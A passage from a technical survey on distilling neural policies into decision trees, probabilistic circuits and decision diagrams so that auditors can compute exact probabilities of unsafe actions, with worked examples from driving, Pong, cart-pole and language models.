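# Distilling neural policies into surrogate models that answer exact queries, for auditing

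## What an exact query is, and why an auditor would put it to a copy

A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each context. A driving policy takes an estimate of the traffic around the vehicle and gives a steering and braking command. A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Anyone with access can run such a network and watch what it does, but an auditor usually wants to know how probable an unsafe action is in a given context, and a few runs aren't enough to find out. For most neural policies, nobody can compute that probability exactly, because it is a sum over too many possible futures.

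One remedy is distillation, in which an auditor trains a simpler model, called the surrogate, on the outputs of the original network. The auditor then runs the query on the surrogate, whose structure allows an exact answer. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's behaviour matches the original's, by a stated measure on a stated set of inputs.

### One question, two policies

Suppose a self-driving truck is on a highway and a car is merging into its lane. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as a loop. A sensor turns the state of the world into an observation, which also depends on uncontrolled conditions such as light and weather. Perception turns the observation into an estimate of the state, the policy turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics turn the state and command into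 the next state.

The context is the starting positions and speeds of the two vehicles. The question also requires someone to choose a probability distribution over everything the context leaves open, and therefore over all the trajectories that could follow. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, assume that at each time step the truck misjudges the car's position by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve that widens with distance. They count an episode as a failure if the truck hits the car.

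For a language model the context is the text so far, say a request for help with a deceptive email. A single token is rarely harmful by itself, so the unsafe "action" is really a whole response, a long run of token choices. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the quantity an auditor would want here as

p(harm | c) = Σₓ p(x | c) · h(x, c)

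where c is the context, x runs over all possible responses, and h is 1 if a judge counts the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. The driving question has the same shape, with trajectories in place of responses.

### Why the original cannot answer

The sum is hard to compute because it has so many terms. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ continuations of length n. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) works out how much computation exact answers require for several kinds of question. Computing the probability of the next token takes one evaluation of the network, while computing the probability that a given token appears K steps from now takes on the order of Vᴷ⁻¹ evaluations.

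A Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the latest one, answers that second question in about KV² steps, because all histories that end in the same token have the same distribution over continuations and the computation can reuse it. A neural model conditions on the entire history, so each prefix has its own distribution and there is nothing to reuse. An auditor can search for the likeliest unsafe continuations and add up their probabilities, but as Boyd and colleagues point out, this gives only a lower bound. An auditor who wants reassurance needs an upper bound.

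The remaining option is sampling, which means running the policy many times and counting how often the event occurs. If the event's true probability is p, the typical relative error after N runs is about 1/√(Np), so estimating a probability of one in a million to within ten percent takes about a hundred million runs. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a junction scenario in a simple simulator where 707,200,000 runs produced 1,028 failures, a rate of 1.45 in a million. Running that scenario and three easier ones took three weeks on a computer cluster.

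With fewer runs, testers usually see no failures, and that result is easy to misread. Warner and colleagues ran a commercial truck planner through 2,000 simulated episodes, which took 26 hours, and saw no collisions. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with any failure rate up to about one in 670. The planner uses rules and optimisation rather than a neural policy, but the testers treated it as a black box, so the statistics are the same. Two methods that search for the sensor errors most likely to cause a crash then each found collisions within 300 episodes.

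Language models show the same pattern. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) sampled inputs rather than outputs. They note that if an output's probability is well below one over the number of samples, the estimate is almost always 0, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

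In an audit, a false zero is probably a worse error than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that underestimates can miss real failure modes, while overestimates cause false alarms and misdirect auditing effort. In their experiments on small transformers, the best estimator depended on how each error was penalized, and a method that tends to overestimate could perform best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

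Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare event from fewer samples. It draws from a second model that produces the bad event more often, then reweights each sample by how much less likely the original model was to produce that sample. Angell and colleagues built such models by pushing the original's internal activations in a harmful direction. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. This makes importance sampling a strong alternative to any surrogate, since each sample is weighted using the original model itself. But it needs a second model that produces the event, and without one the estimate is zero again. Wu and Hilton observe that finding such a model is at least as hard as finding an input that triggers the behaviour.

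### Models that can answer

An exact query is a question whose answer comes out of the model without sampling error. Whether one is feasible depends on the model and the question together. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2024), in *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models*, call a model tractable for a query if it yields the exact answer in time polynomial in the size of the model and the input, and a model can be tractable for one query and not for another. Four queries matter most for auditing:

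- A marginal is the probability of a partial description, such as "the vehicle swerves", whatever the weather.
- A conditional is the probability of one thing given another, such as a swerve given rain. It is a ratio of two marginals.
- The most probable case is the single likeliest full assignment of values, for instance the likeliest situation in which the policy swerves.
- A count is the number of inputs that lead to a given output.

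Decision trees and decision diagrams are the simplest models that can answer exact queries. Both pass an input through a series of yes/no tests until they reach an answer; in a diagram, branches may rejoin, which saves space. Suppose a policy acts unsafely exactly when the road is wet and the vehicle is either fast or close to the one in front. A diagram tests "wet", then "fast", then "close". An auditor can count the unsafe inputs from the bottom up. On a wet road, three of the four combinations of "fast" and "close" are unsafe, and on a dry road none are, so the total is three of eight. If the road is wet with probability 0.1, the vehicle fast with probability 0.2 and close with probability 0.05, all independently, the same pass gives the probability of an unsafe action as 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.024. Multiplying these probabilities along the branches relies on independence, and real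 speeds and distances are hardly independent.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares how hard it is, in decision diagrams and in neural networks, to count the completions that give a "yes" when some inputs are fixed and the rest are free. The count takes polynomial time for free binary decision diagrams, which test each variable at most once on any path. This result also covers decision trees over yes/no features, since *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes a decision tree as a free binary decision diagram whose graph is a tree. For a multilayer network the count is #P-complete, so computer scientists believe it has no polynomial-time algorithm. The count is #P-complete even for a single artificial neuron, although it can be approximated efficiently in that case. Under standard assumptions, no efficient approximation exists for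 multilayer networks.

Probabilistic circuits are more general. A circuit is a graph of weighted sums and products, with simple distributions over single variables at its leaves, and it represents a probability distribution over all the variables together. In a circuit with five nodes, for example, one leaf gives the weather (rain 0.2, dry 0.8) and two leaves give the action. The first action leaf has brake 0.6, hold 0.4 and swerve 0, and the second has brake 0, hold 0.4 and swerve 0.6. A sum node mixes the two action leaves with weight 0.5 each, and a product node at the top multiplies the mixture by the weather leaf. The probability of rain together with a swerve is 0.2 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.06.

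Three structural rules decide what else one can ask of it.

A circuit is decomposable if the parts it multiplies together concern different variables, and smooth if the parts it adds together concern the same variables. This circuit is both, because its product joins weather to action and its sum joins action to action. The marginal probability of a swerve can therefore be computed in one pass. Setting the weather leaf to its total, 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, gives 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. In a circuit with a thousand variables, the same method replaces a sum over too many cases to list. The method fails without decomposability. If the top node multiplied two copies of the weather leaf, the true total would be 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, but the single pass would give 1 × 1 = 1. Darwiche (2022), in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, describes this as the difference between a circuit that can be used to look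 up values and one that can be used to reason about them.

Determinism means that for any full assignment at most one input to each sum is nonzero. The five-node circuit is not deterministic, because "hold" makes both action leaves nonzero. Its marginals are still correct, but the usual fast method for finding the most probable case, which replaces each sum by a maximum, gives the wrong answer. It returns a dry road with either braking or swerving, at 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The right answer is a dry road and "hold", at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, but the circuit splits that probability between two leaves and the maximum counts only half of it. Darwiche records that some earlier work used the method on circuits without determinism and did not notice that it was no longer correct.

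The hidden Markov model (HMM) is the most important circuit for text. It has a hidden state that changes over time and emits one token at each step. The circuit sums over the possible hidden states. It is smooth and decomposable but usually not deterministic, because several states can emit the same token.

| Model | Marginals and conditionals | Most probable case | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or free decision diagram | Yes, for independent inputs | Yes, for independent inputs | Yes |
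| Smooth, decomposable circuit, including HMMs | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |
| The same with determinism | Yes | Yes | Yes, for circuits that represent yes/no functions |

Besides avoiding sampling noise, these models can answer queries about events that nobody had chosen before training. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point about the HMM they use as a stand-in for a language model in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*. An auditor who later thinks of a new kind of unsafe text can query the same HMM about it, and part of the calculation carries over from one context to the next.

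*Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) notes that the rules that make queries fast also limit what a circuit can represent. It cites a proof that tractable marginals require decomposability, so a circuit can't drop that rule and keep the speed. A surrogate that answers exactly will therefore usually be a cruder model than its original.

### What can still be wrong with an exact answer

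An exact answer is exact only for the surrogate, under an assumed distribution of contexts and a formal definition of "unsafe". An error in any of these three can make the audit wrong without showing up in the calculation.

**The surrogate differs from the original.** Two common measures of the difference are total variation distance and KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. KL divergence is the average extra log loss from using one distribution in place of another, and it is the usual training objective in distillation. An audit can fail even when both are small. For example, if the total variation distance is 0.01, an event with a probability of one in a million under the surrogate may have a probability of one in a hundred under the original.

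Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, for example, studied an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network estimates from camera images how far a taxiing plane is from the centre line and at what angle. They replaced the camera and network with a small table of probabilities, measured on 11,108 images, that gives how often the network reports each possible position for each true position. Combining the table with simple models of the controller and the plane gives a Markov chain, from which a standard program can compute the probability that the plane ever leaves the taxiway.

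In the table for the angle, 2,101 images truly belong to the middle of three categories. The network put 91 of them in the first category, 2,010 in the middle one and none in the last. The chain therefore gives misreading a middle image as the last category a probability of zero, though the data are consistent with a rate of up to about one in 700. Because such estimates can be off, Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute confidence intervals that take the number of images into account. But the chain also draws each misreading independently at every step, and the intervals don't correct for that. A low sun that causes a misreading now will probably cause another a moment later, and a run of errors in the same direction could take a plane off the taxiway.

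**The real contexts differ from the assumed ones.** The same analysis assumes that the images are representative and that their distribution stays fixed. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes this a little by giving each scenario its own table of perception errors. Peper and colleagues go further and try to measure the mismatch. They compute a safety bound from data in one environment, collect new data in a second, and estimate the probability that the second environment falls within the range of behaviour the bound covers. The result gives a confidence that the model still applies and a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe if it does.

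For language models the mismatch can be very large. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an exact figure for one wording is a poor guide to similar wordings. People who write jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) deliberately choose their contexts, and no distribution of ordinary requests covers those.

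**The formal definition of "unsafe" differs from the intended one.** Warner and colleagues scored the same 300 simulated episodes by several measures. Nine episodes ended in a collision, and nineteen came within 1.5 seconds of one. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so Warner and colleagues blame the planner for only the other five. An auditor could defend nineteen, nine or five as the number of unsafe episodes, and an exact method would return the count for whichever definition the auditor had written down.

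With text, exactness also restricts which definitions an auditor can use. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) describes two obstacles. The language model's distribution lacks the structure that would make sums easy, and the property of interest can lack it too. An auditor can compile a ban on certain phrases into a graph and combine it with a tractable model, but can't do the same for toxicity. The paper's example is "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky although no particular word in it is. In practice a neural classifier decides such cases, and even a single neuron is intractable to compile in this way. So an auditor who wants an exact answer will often have to replace the intended definition with a cruder one, such as a list of forbidden phrases. Angell's group instead accepted sampling error and kept a neural judge, which grades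 each answer on a five-step scale and counts the top two steps as harmful.

### Replacing, steering and auditing

The first of these errors matters more for some uses of a surrogate than for others, and most of the relevant research was not done for auditing.

A surrogate can replace the original. An engineer distils a neural controller into a decision tree, verifies the tree and installs it in the network's place. Because the network no longer acts, a difference between the two isn't a safety problem in itself, and it may even be welcome. *Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a circuit can fit image data better than the neural model it was distilled from. That helps anyone who wants to use the circuit, but it is a warning to an auditor of the neural model, because a circuit that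 fits better is no longer a faithful copy and may not reproduce the model's mistakes.

A surrogate can also steer the original model, as in the work of Yidou-Weng and colleagues. Before each token, their HMM estimates how likely the rest of the text is to satisfy some requirement, and that estimate shifts the language model's choice. On their test of toxic language, average toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.015. The language model still supplies the text, which the experimenters can check directly. A surrogate can get many probabilities wrong and still steer usefully, so successful steering is weak evidence that its probabilities are right.

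The surrogate can also serve as evidence about the original, which stays in use. Only this use is an audit of the original, and it requires the surrogate's number to be right. Suppose the surrogate puts the rate of an unsafe action at one in a million, while the original's true rate is one in a thousand. Steering with that surrogate might still work tolerably, and a vehicle that runs on the surrogate would have the lower rate, but an audit of the original would reach a false conclusion. The taxiing study comes closest to this use, since it built its table to learn about a system that keeps its camera and network. Its surrogate also had an advantage that a copy of a language model lacks, because the perception errors it had to reproduce were mostly common enough to count. In one row of the angle table, they occurred in nearly half of the images. When the behaviour is rare, checking the surrogate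 directly against the original takes the same enormous samples that the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

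## Decision trees copied from game-playing and control networks

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the method that most later work on tree policies builds on or competes with. Bastani and colleagues designed it to replace networks that play games or control machines, not to audit them. It deliberately gives up fidelity to the network in places, and an auditor who uses it has to know where.

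### How VIPER builds a tree

The simplest way to copy a policy is to record the states the network visits and the actions it takes, and fit a tree to the record. The trouble starts when the tree runs on its own. One small mistake takes it to a state the network never reached, where the tree has no examples behind it, so further mistakes become more likely. DAgger, an earlier imitation method, deals with this by running the copy and looking up what the network would have done in the states the copy reached. VIPER does the same and also weights each state by how much a mistake there would cost. Each round has five steps:

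1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the current policy is the network itself.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new sample from the pool, choosing each state with a probability proportional to the cost of the worst action in that state.
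5. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one yes/no split at a time.

After a fixed number of rounds (80 for Atari Pong), VIPER returns the best tree it has found.

The cost comes from two quantities. V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The tree's loss in state s is

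V(s) − Q(s, tree(s))

This loss is zero where the tree picks the network's action, and close to zero where it picks a different action that is about as good. The expected sum of the loss over the states the tree visits in an episode equals the reward the tree gives up relative to the network. The weight in step 4, V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), uses the worst action instead of the tree's action. VIPER therefore samples states where some action would be disastrous far more often than states where the choice of action makes little difference. For training methods that produce action probabilities but no Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of the action's probability instead.

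The weighting improves the guarantee. Write J for a policy's expected cost (its total reward with the sign reversed) and T for the number of steps in an episode. The bounds are

DAgger: J(tree) ≤ J(network) + uTε + Õ(1)

with cost weights: J(tree) ≤ J(network) + Tε + Õ(1)

For DAgger, ε is the training error, roughly the share of wrong actions, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. In the second bound, ε already weights each wrong action by the reward it loses. The Õ(1) remainder grows at most logarithmically.

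Suppose a tree differs from the network in 1% of steps on a 200-step balancing task that gives one point per step. One wrong action can drop the pole and lose all later points, so u is about 200. Ignoring the remainder, DAgger's bound on the loss is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, twice the maximum score for an episode. If the tree and the network disagree only in states where even the worst action loses at most one point, the weighted bound is only 2 points.

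The theorem doesn't strictly cover trees, because it assumes a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters and a tree's loss isn't. VIPER is therefore a heuristic version of the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues analysed. The theorem also bounds only how much reward the copy loses, so a tree that earns the same reward through quite different actions still satisfies it.

### When the better tree agrees less

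Bastani and colleagues use a small decision problem to show why they don't simply count disagreements. With one choice of sizes, the player starts at 0 on a row of squares numbered −9 to 9. Reaching square 9 earns 29.5 points, going down from square −8 earns 30, and walking past −8 to the left end earns nothing. The network walks left to −8 and goes down.

A copy that always moves left matches the network on nine of the ten squares it visits, but it misses the turn at −8 and earns 0. A copy that always moves right differs from the network on nine of the ten squares it visits, but it earns 29.5. The first copy has fewer disagreements with the network, while the second has a lower VIPER loss.

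The copy that always moves right scores higher and is clearly the better choice for someone who needs a player, but an auditor should want neither copy. The network never moves right during the game, yet an auditor who used the higher-scoring copy to find out how often it does would conclude that it moves right every time.

In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) copied a Pong network into trees of limited size and measured how far the states each tree visits differ from those the network visits. Ordinary VIPER reached the full score of 21.0, at a distance of 0.3445 on their scale. Their own method, which learns only from states the network visits and takes account of the cost of every action, scored about as well at 0.0871. A version of VIPER that also learned only from the network's states stayed about as close as their method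 but lost badly, scoring −7.6. A tree's score therefore did not show how closely the states it visited matched the network's. Li and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to VIPER's pooled data, which includes states that the network might never encounter but that still affect the tree's structure.

An auditor could perhaps keep VIPER's loop but weight wrong actions by how much they raise the probability of the unsafe event, rather than by how much reward they lose. The tree would then be most accurate in the states that matter most to the audit. But this requires estimating that probability for each state and action, which is close to what the auditor was trying to find out.

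### What the proofs covered

The most impressive copy in the VIPER paper is a decision tree that plays Atari Pong, though the paper's proof about it is its most modest. The original, a deep Q-network that learns the value of each action directly from the screen, scored a perfect 21.0 averaged over 50 games. The tree takes as input seven numbers extracted from the images, such as the position and speed of the ball, and it also scored 21.0 with 769 nodes. A tree trained with DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. Because the tree doesn't read pixels itself, an audit of it would not reveal mistakes the network makes in reading them.

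Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how Atari Pong moves, so they couldn't prove that the tree wins. Instead, they computed its robustness, meaning the largest change in the seven inputs that is guaranteed to leave the action unchanged. Every leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs, so the computation finds the nearest box with a different action. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. For comparison, they trained a network on the same seven inputs and ran Reluplex on it, a leading tool for verifying networks at the time. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

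For a stronger result, they wrote a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the ball bounces without friction. The network and a 31-node tree both kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in every test. Both the game and the tree are piecewise linear, meaning that within each region of states, the next state is a linear function of the current one. They could therefore write "the ball starts in the upper half and doesn't come back within 40 steps" as a logical formula and use Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check it. If no such values exist, the ball always comes back, and by repeating the argument, the tree never loses. The 40-step limit assumes a minimum vertical speed for the ball.

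Z3 found a case where the tree loses. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. This flaw had not shown up in 50 perfect test games. Bastani and colleagues could fix it either by adding a node at the top of the tree to force a safer action in that region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After each repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Every check took less than five seconds.

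The last task was cart-pole, a standard benchmark in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. A three-node tree, with one test and two actions, earned the full 200 points. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the physics.

They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to upright from any nearby state. The reward only required the pole not to fall, so neither the network nor its tree was stable, although both had perfect scores. For what became the best-known stability result in this line of work, they instead copied a classical controller computed from the equations of motion, not a neural network. This produced a three-node tree with a linear formula at each leaf. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, they proved in 3.9 seconds that the tree is stable whenever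 all four state variables start within 0.03 of zero.

The ten-step limit turned out to matter. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new cart-pole trees with the VIPER recipe and chose three that scored at least 490 out of 500. Their verifier splits the full set of starting states into boxes wherever the tree's action changes. It then moves each box forward one step, enlarging it slightly as a precaution, and repeats the process. If no box ever touches an unsafe state, the tree is proved safe. A box that touches one doesn't prove the tree unsafe, because the enlargement may be the cause.

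All three trees passed for ten steps, but none passed for 200. König and colleagues found actual episodes in which two of the trees fail before step 200. One of these two fails from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of a thousand episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

### Exact probabilities from a tree

These proofs answer yes-or-no questions, but a tree can also give exact probabilities. Suppose a tree takes two sensor readings, x and y, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It brakes if x is below 0.3. Otherwise, it accelerates if y is below 0.5 and brakes if not. An auditor wants the probability that it accelerates, given that x is above 0.2.

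The only leaf whose action is to accelerate covers the box with x from 0.3 to 1 and y from 0 to 0.5, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The whole box satisfies the condition, which has probability 0.8, so the probability of accelerating given the condition is 0.35/0.8 = 0.4375.

The same method works for a larger tree, with more boxes. The program trims each leaf's box to the condition, computes its probability and adds up the probabilities of the boxes whose leaves choose the action in question. VIPER's Pong tree has 385 leaves, so any such query involves at most 385 boxes. The distribution of inputs can make the problem hard. If y always equals x, both readings are still uniform, but the tree accelerates only when x is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the answer drops to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the inputs are correlated, the auditor needs a model of them that can give the exact probability of a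 box.

Answering a query about what happens over many steps also requires a model of how the environment responds. This is usually a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and gives, for each state and action, the probability of each next state. As Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, a policy that fixes the action in every state turns this into a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no actions left to choose. Solving a set of linear equations then gives the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

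Take a vehicle whose gap to the car in front is either wide or narrow. The tree accelerates when the gap is wide and brakes when it is narrow. After accelerating, the vehicle either reaches its exit or finds the gap narrow, with probability 0.5 each. After braking, it collides with probability 0.01, and otherwise the gap is wide again. Let w and n be the probabilities of an eventual collision from a wide and a narrow gap. Then

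w = 0.5n

n = 0.01 + 0.99w

and the solution is n ≈ 0.0198 and w ≈ 0.0099. A trip that begins with a wide gap ends in a collision about 1% of the time, however many times the gap narrows and widens on the way. To get the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps, the auditor multiplies the chain forward instead of solving the equations.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) did this for copies of real networks. Each network steers a drone, and the drones exchange messages as they search a simulated 20 × 20 grid for targets. Farooq and Iqbal copied each network into a tree with about 1,800 internal nodes, which picked the network's action in 97.9% of held-out states. These trees used 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used the raw observations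 matched only 78.2% of actions.

They then translated the trees into a Markov chain for PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities. Modeling all five drones at once would require too many joint states, so the chain follows two drones at a time and represents the others by statistics from simulated runs. Adding the collision probabilities for the ten pairs gave a total of 0.3% per episode, below the limit of 1%. The calculation took 52 minutes. PRISM's arithmetic adds no sampling error, but the transition probabilities for the other drones were estimated from samples.

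### Smaller trees and better trees

VIPER's trees are limited by the quality of the network they copy, so some researchers train trees without one. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) improve a tree directly from the rewards it earns. With at most 16 leaves, their trees averaged 494 points on cart-pole, against 367 for VIPER's. On a task of crossing a dangerous three-dimensional grid, their trees scored 49.3 and VIPER's scored 0. VIPER did better on other tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, where it scored −207 against their −628.

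VIPER's score of 0 is more interesting to an auditor than the directly optimised tree's 49.3. The deep Q-network that VIPER copied had also scored 0 on that task, so VIPER's tree reproduced a real failure of the network. The directly optimised tree was not copied from a network, so an audit of it would cover only the tree itself.

Two other recent papers measure how well copied trees perform on harder tasks. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. *DiPRL* (2026) compared a method that learns small programs against VIPER. The table gives some of the returns (total reward per episode). Returns are comparable within a row but not always between rows, because the task versions and the networks' training differ.

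| Task | Size of tree | Tree's return | Network's return | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21.0 | 21.0 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Two-legged walking | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |
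| Cart-pole | up to 16 leaves | 367 | 306 | Vos and Verwer |
| Lunar Lander | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Lunar Lander | not given | 164 | 283 | *DiPRL* |
| Finding a key and opening a door | not given | 0.55 | 0.97 | *DiPRL* |

In two rows, the tree did better than the network it was copied from. Ringer and Tokic suggest that their Lunar Lander network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. For an auditor, a tree that outscores its network is the same warning sign as a circuit that fits the data better than its original.

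Agreement also falls on harder tasks. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) copied networks into ordered lists of rules, which are similar to decision trees. The lists matched the network in more than 95% of states on cart-pole, but levelled off at about 78% on Lunar Lander, whose state has eight dimensions.

Many researchers want trees small enough for a person to read, and such trees exist for easy tasks. Vos and Verwer found that a tree with four leaves can balance cart-pole almost perfectly. Ringer and Tokic remove the branches a tree uses least, run it again, and restore them if the reward drops too far. This reduced a cart-pole tree to six leaves without loss. On a version of Lunar Lander, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then rose to 206 with 32. Returns varied so much between episodes that the recovery may be partly luck.

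If the environment's probabilities are known, a program can compute how much performance a tree loses with each cut. Andriushchenko and colleagues cut one tree from 236 internal nodes to 22 while losing less than 1% of its performance. They don't require the small tree to imitate a given policy, because one optimal policy can need a large tree when another needs only a small one. In some of their problems, a tree of depth 2 was optimal, but the optimal policy that a standard program computed didn't fit into a tree of depth 5.

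In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) let the user set the permitted loss and check the finished tree against it. Their example is a robot that has to reach a repair site on a slippery hillside without hitting obstacles. An exact tree for the best controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out states where the choice makes no difference, or which the robot never reaches, reduces the tree to 21 nodes, and allowing the probability of success to drop by 0.001 reduces it to five. These trees come from a controller computed from the known model, not from a network.

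Pruning branches that barely affect the reward is a sound way to build controllers, since the loss has a proven limit. For auditing, I think it removes the wrong branches. A branch for a situation that comes up once in ten thousand runs has almost no effect on the reward, so it is among the first to be removed, yet it may cover the only situation where the original policy does something unsafe. A permitted error of 0.001 is also a thousand times larger than a one-in-a-million risk, so it could hide one.

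When a proof fails, König and colleagues trace the failure back to the states it came from and train the tree further from those states. On a task where a car must rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree proved to reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, while the average return fell from 496 to 423. These trees were trained on rewards, not copied from a network, but the same method would move a copied tree further from the original network with every round.

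### Carrying a proof back to the network

Toy Pong shows that a result about the tree need not hold for the network. Bastani and colleagues note that the network correctly handled the case near the edge of the screen where the tree lost. They had no way of knowing whether the network had losing cases of its own. If the checks had been used to audit the network, the first would have raised a false alarm, and the later proof that the repaired tree never loses would not have shown that the network never loses.

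Farooq and Iqbal bound the network's probability of a bad event using the tree's probability. Suppose the tree and the network disagree in a fraction ε of steps, and an episode has H steps. They produce the same trajectory until they first disagree, so the probability that their trajectories diverge during an episode is at most Hε. The network's probability of a bad event is therefore at most the tree's probability plus Hε. For the drones, ε is 0.021 and H is 200, so Hε is 4.2 and the bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

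To keep the chance of any disagreement over 200 steps below one in a million, the tree and the network would have to disagree on fewer than five in a billion states. Confirming that by sampling would take about 600 million independent states with no disagreements. The states would also have to come from situations the network meets in use, since agreement on other states wouldn't show how often the two disagree in use.

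Because the bound was useless, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes with each of five random seeds. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, close to the 0.3% computed from the trees. The probability of capturing every target differed more, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. This is a reasonable check on the method, but an auditor could have estimated the collision rate from the simulation alone, because collisions, like most of the taxiing system's perception errors, were common enough to count.

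To extend a proof about the tree to the network, the auditor must also prove that the two agree. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of states, so for each leaf the auditor can try to prove that the network chooses the leaf's action everywhere in the box. If this succeeds for every box that the system can reach, the two policies behave identically, and everything proved about the tree holds for the network under the same model of the environment. But each check requires verifying the network itself, the kind of task on which Reluplex ran for up to an hour at a single point.

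If the auditor can't prove agreement throughout a box, they can still get an upper limit by assuming that the network always takes the worst available action there. In the example of the two gaps, suppose the auditor can prove agreement only when the gap is wide. Suppose also that accelerating into a narrow gap causes a collision with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves the gap wide. The equation for a narrow gap becomes n = 0.2 + 0.8w, and the limit for a trip that starts with a wide gap rises from about 1% to about 17%.

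## Small binary networks compiled exactly into decision diagrams

A program can convert some very small neural networks into decision diagrams that give the same output as the original network on every input. Because the program derives the diagram directly from the network's weights, an auditor doesn't need to prove that the two agree. This technique, called knowledge compilation, requires one large calculation, after which the auditor can quickly compute counts and probabilities for many queries.

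The technique requires a binary network, in which all inputs and neuron outputs are 0 or 1. The networks in the main experiments are classifiers of handwritten digits or house prices rather than policies, but a policy that reads yes/no features and chooses between a few actions has the same form.

### One neuron as a diagram

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) treats each neuron as a threshold test. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. In the paper's example, the inputs A, B and C have weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, and the threshold is 0.52. Across all eight input combinations, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of these conditions hold: A is 1, B is 1, C is 0. Slightly different weights would give the same function, so the decision diagram doesn't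 need to contain the exact weights.

Suppose a vehicle has three obstacle detectors, and a neuron applies the brakes when at least two of them are on. A diagram for this neuron tests the detectors in order:

1. Test detector 1.
2. Test detector 2. This takes two nodes, one for each result of the first test. If both detectors are on, the vehicle brakes, and if both are off, it doesn't.
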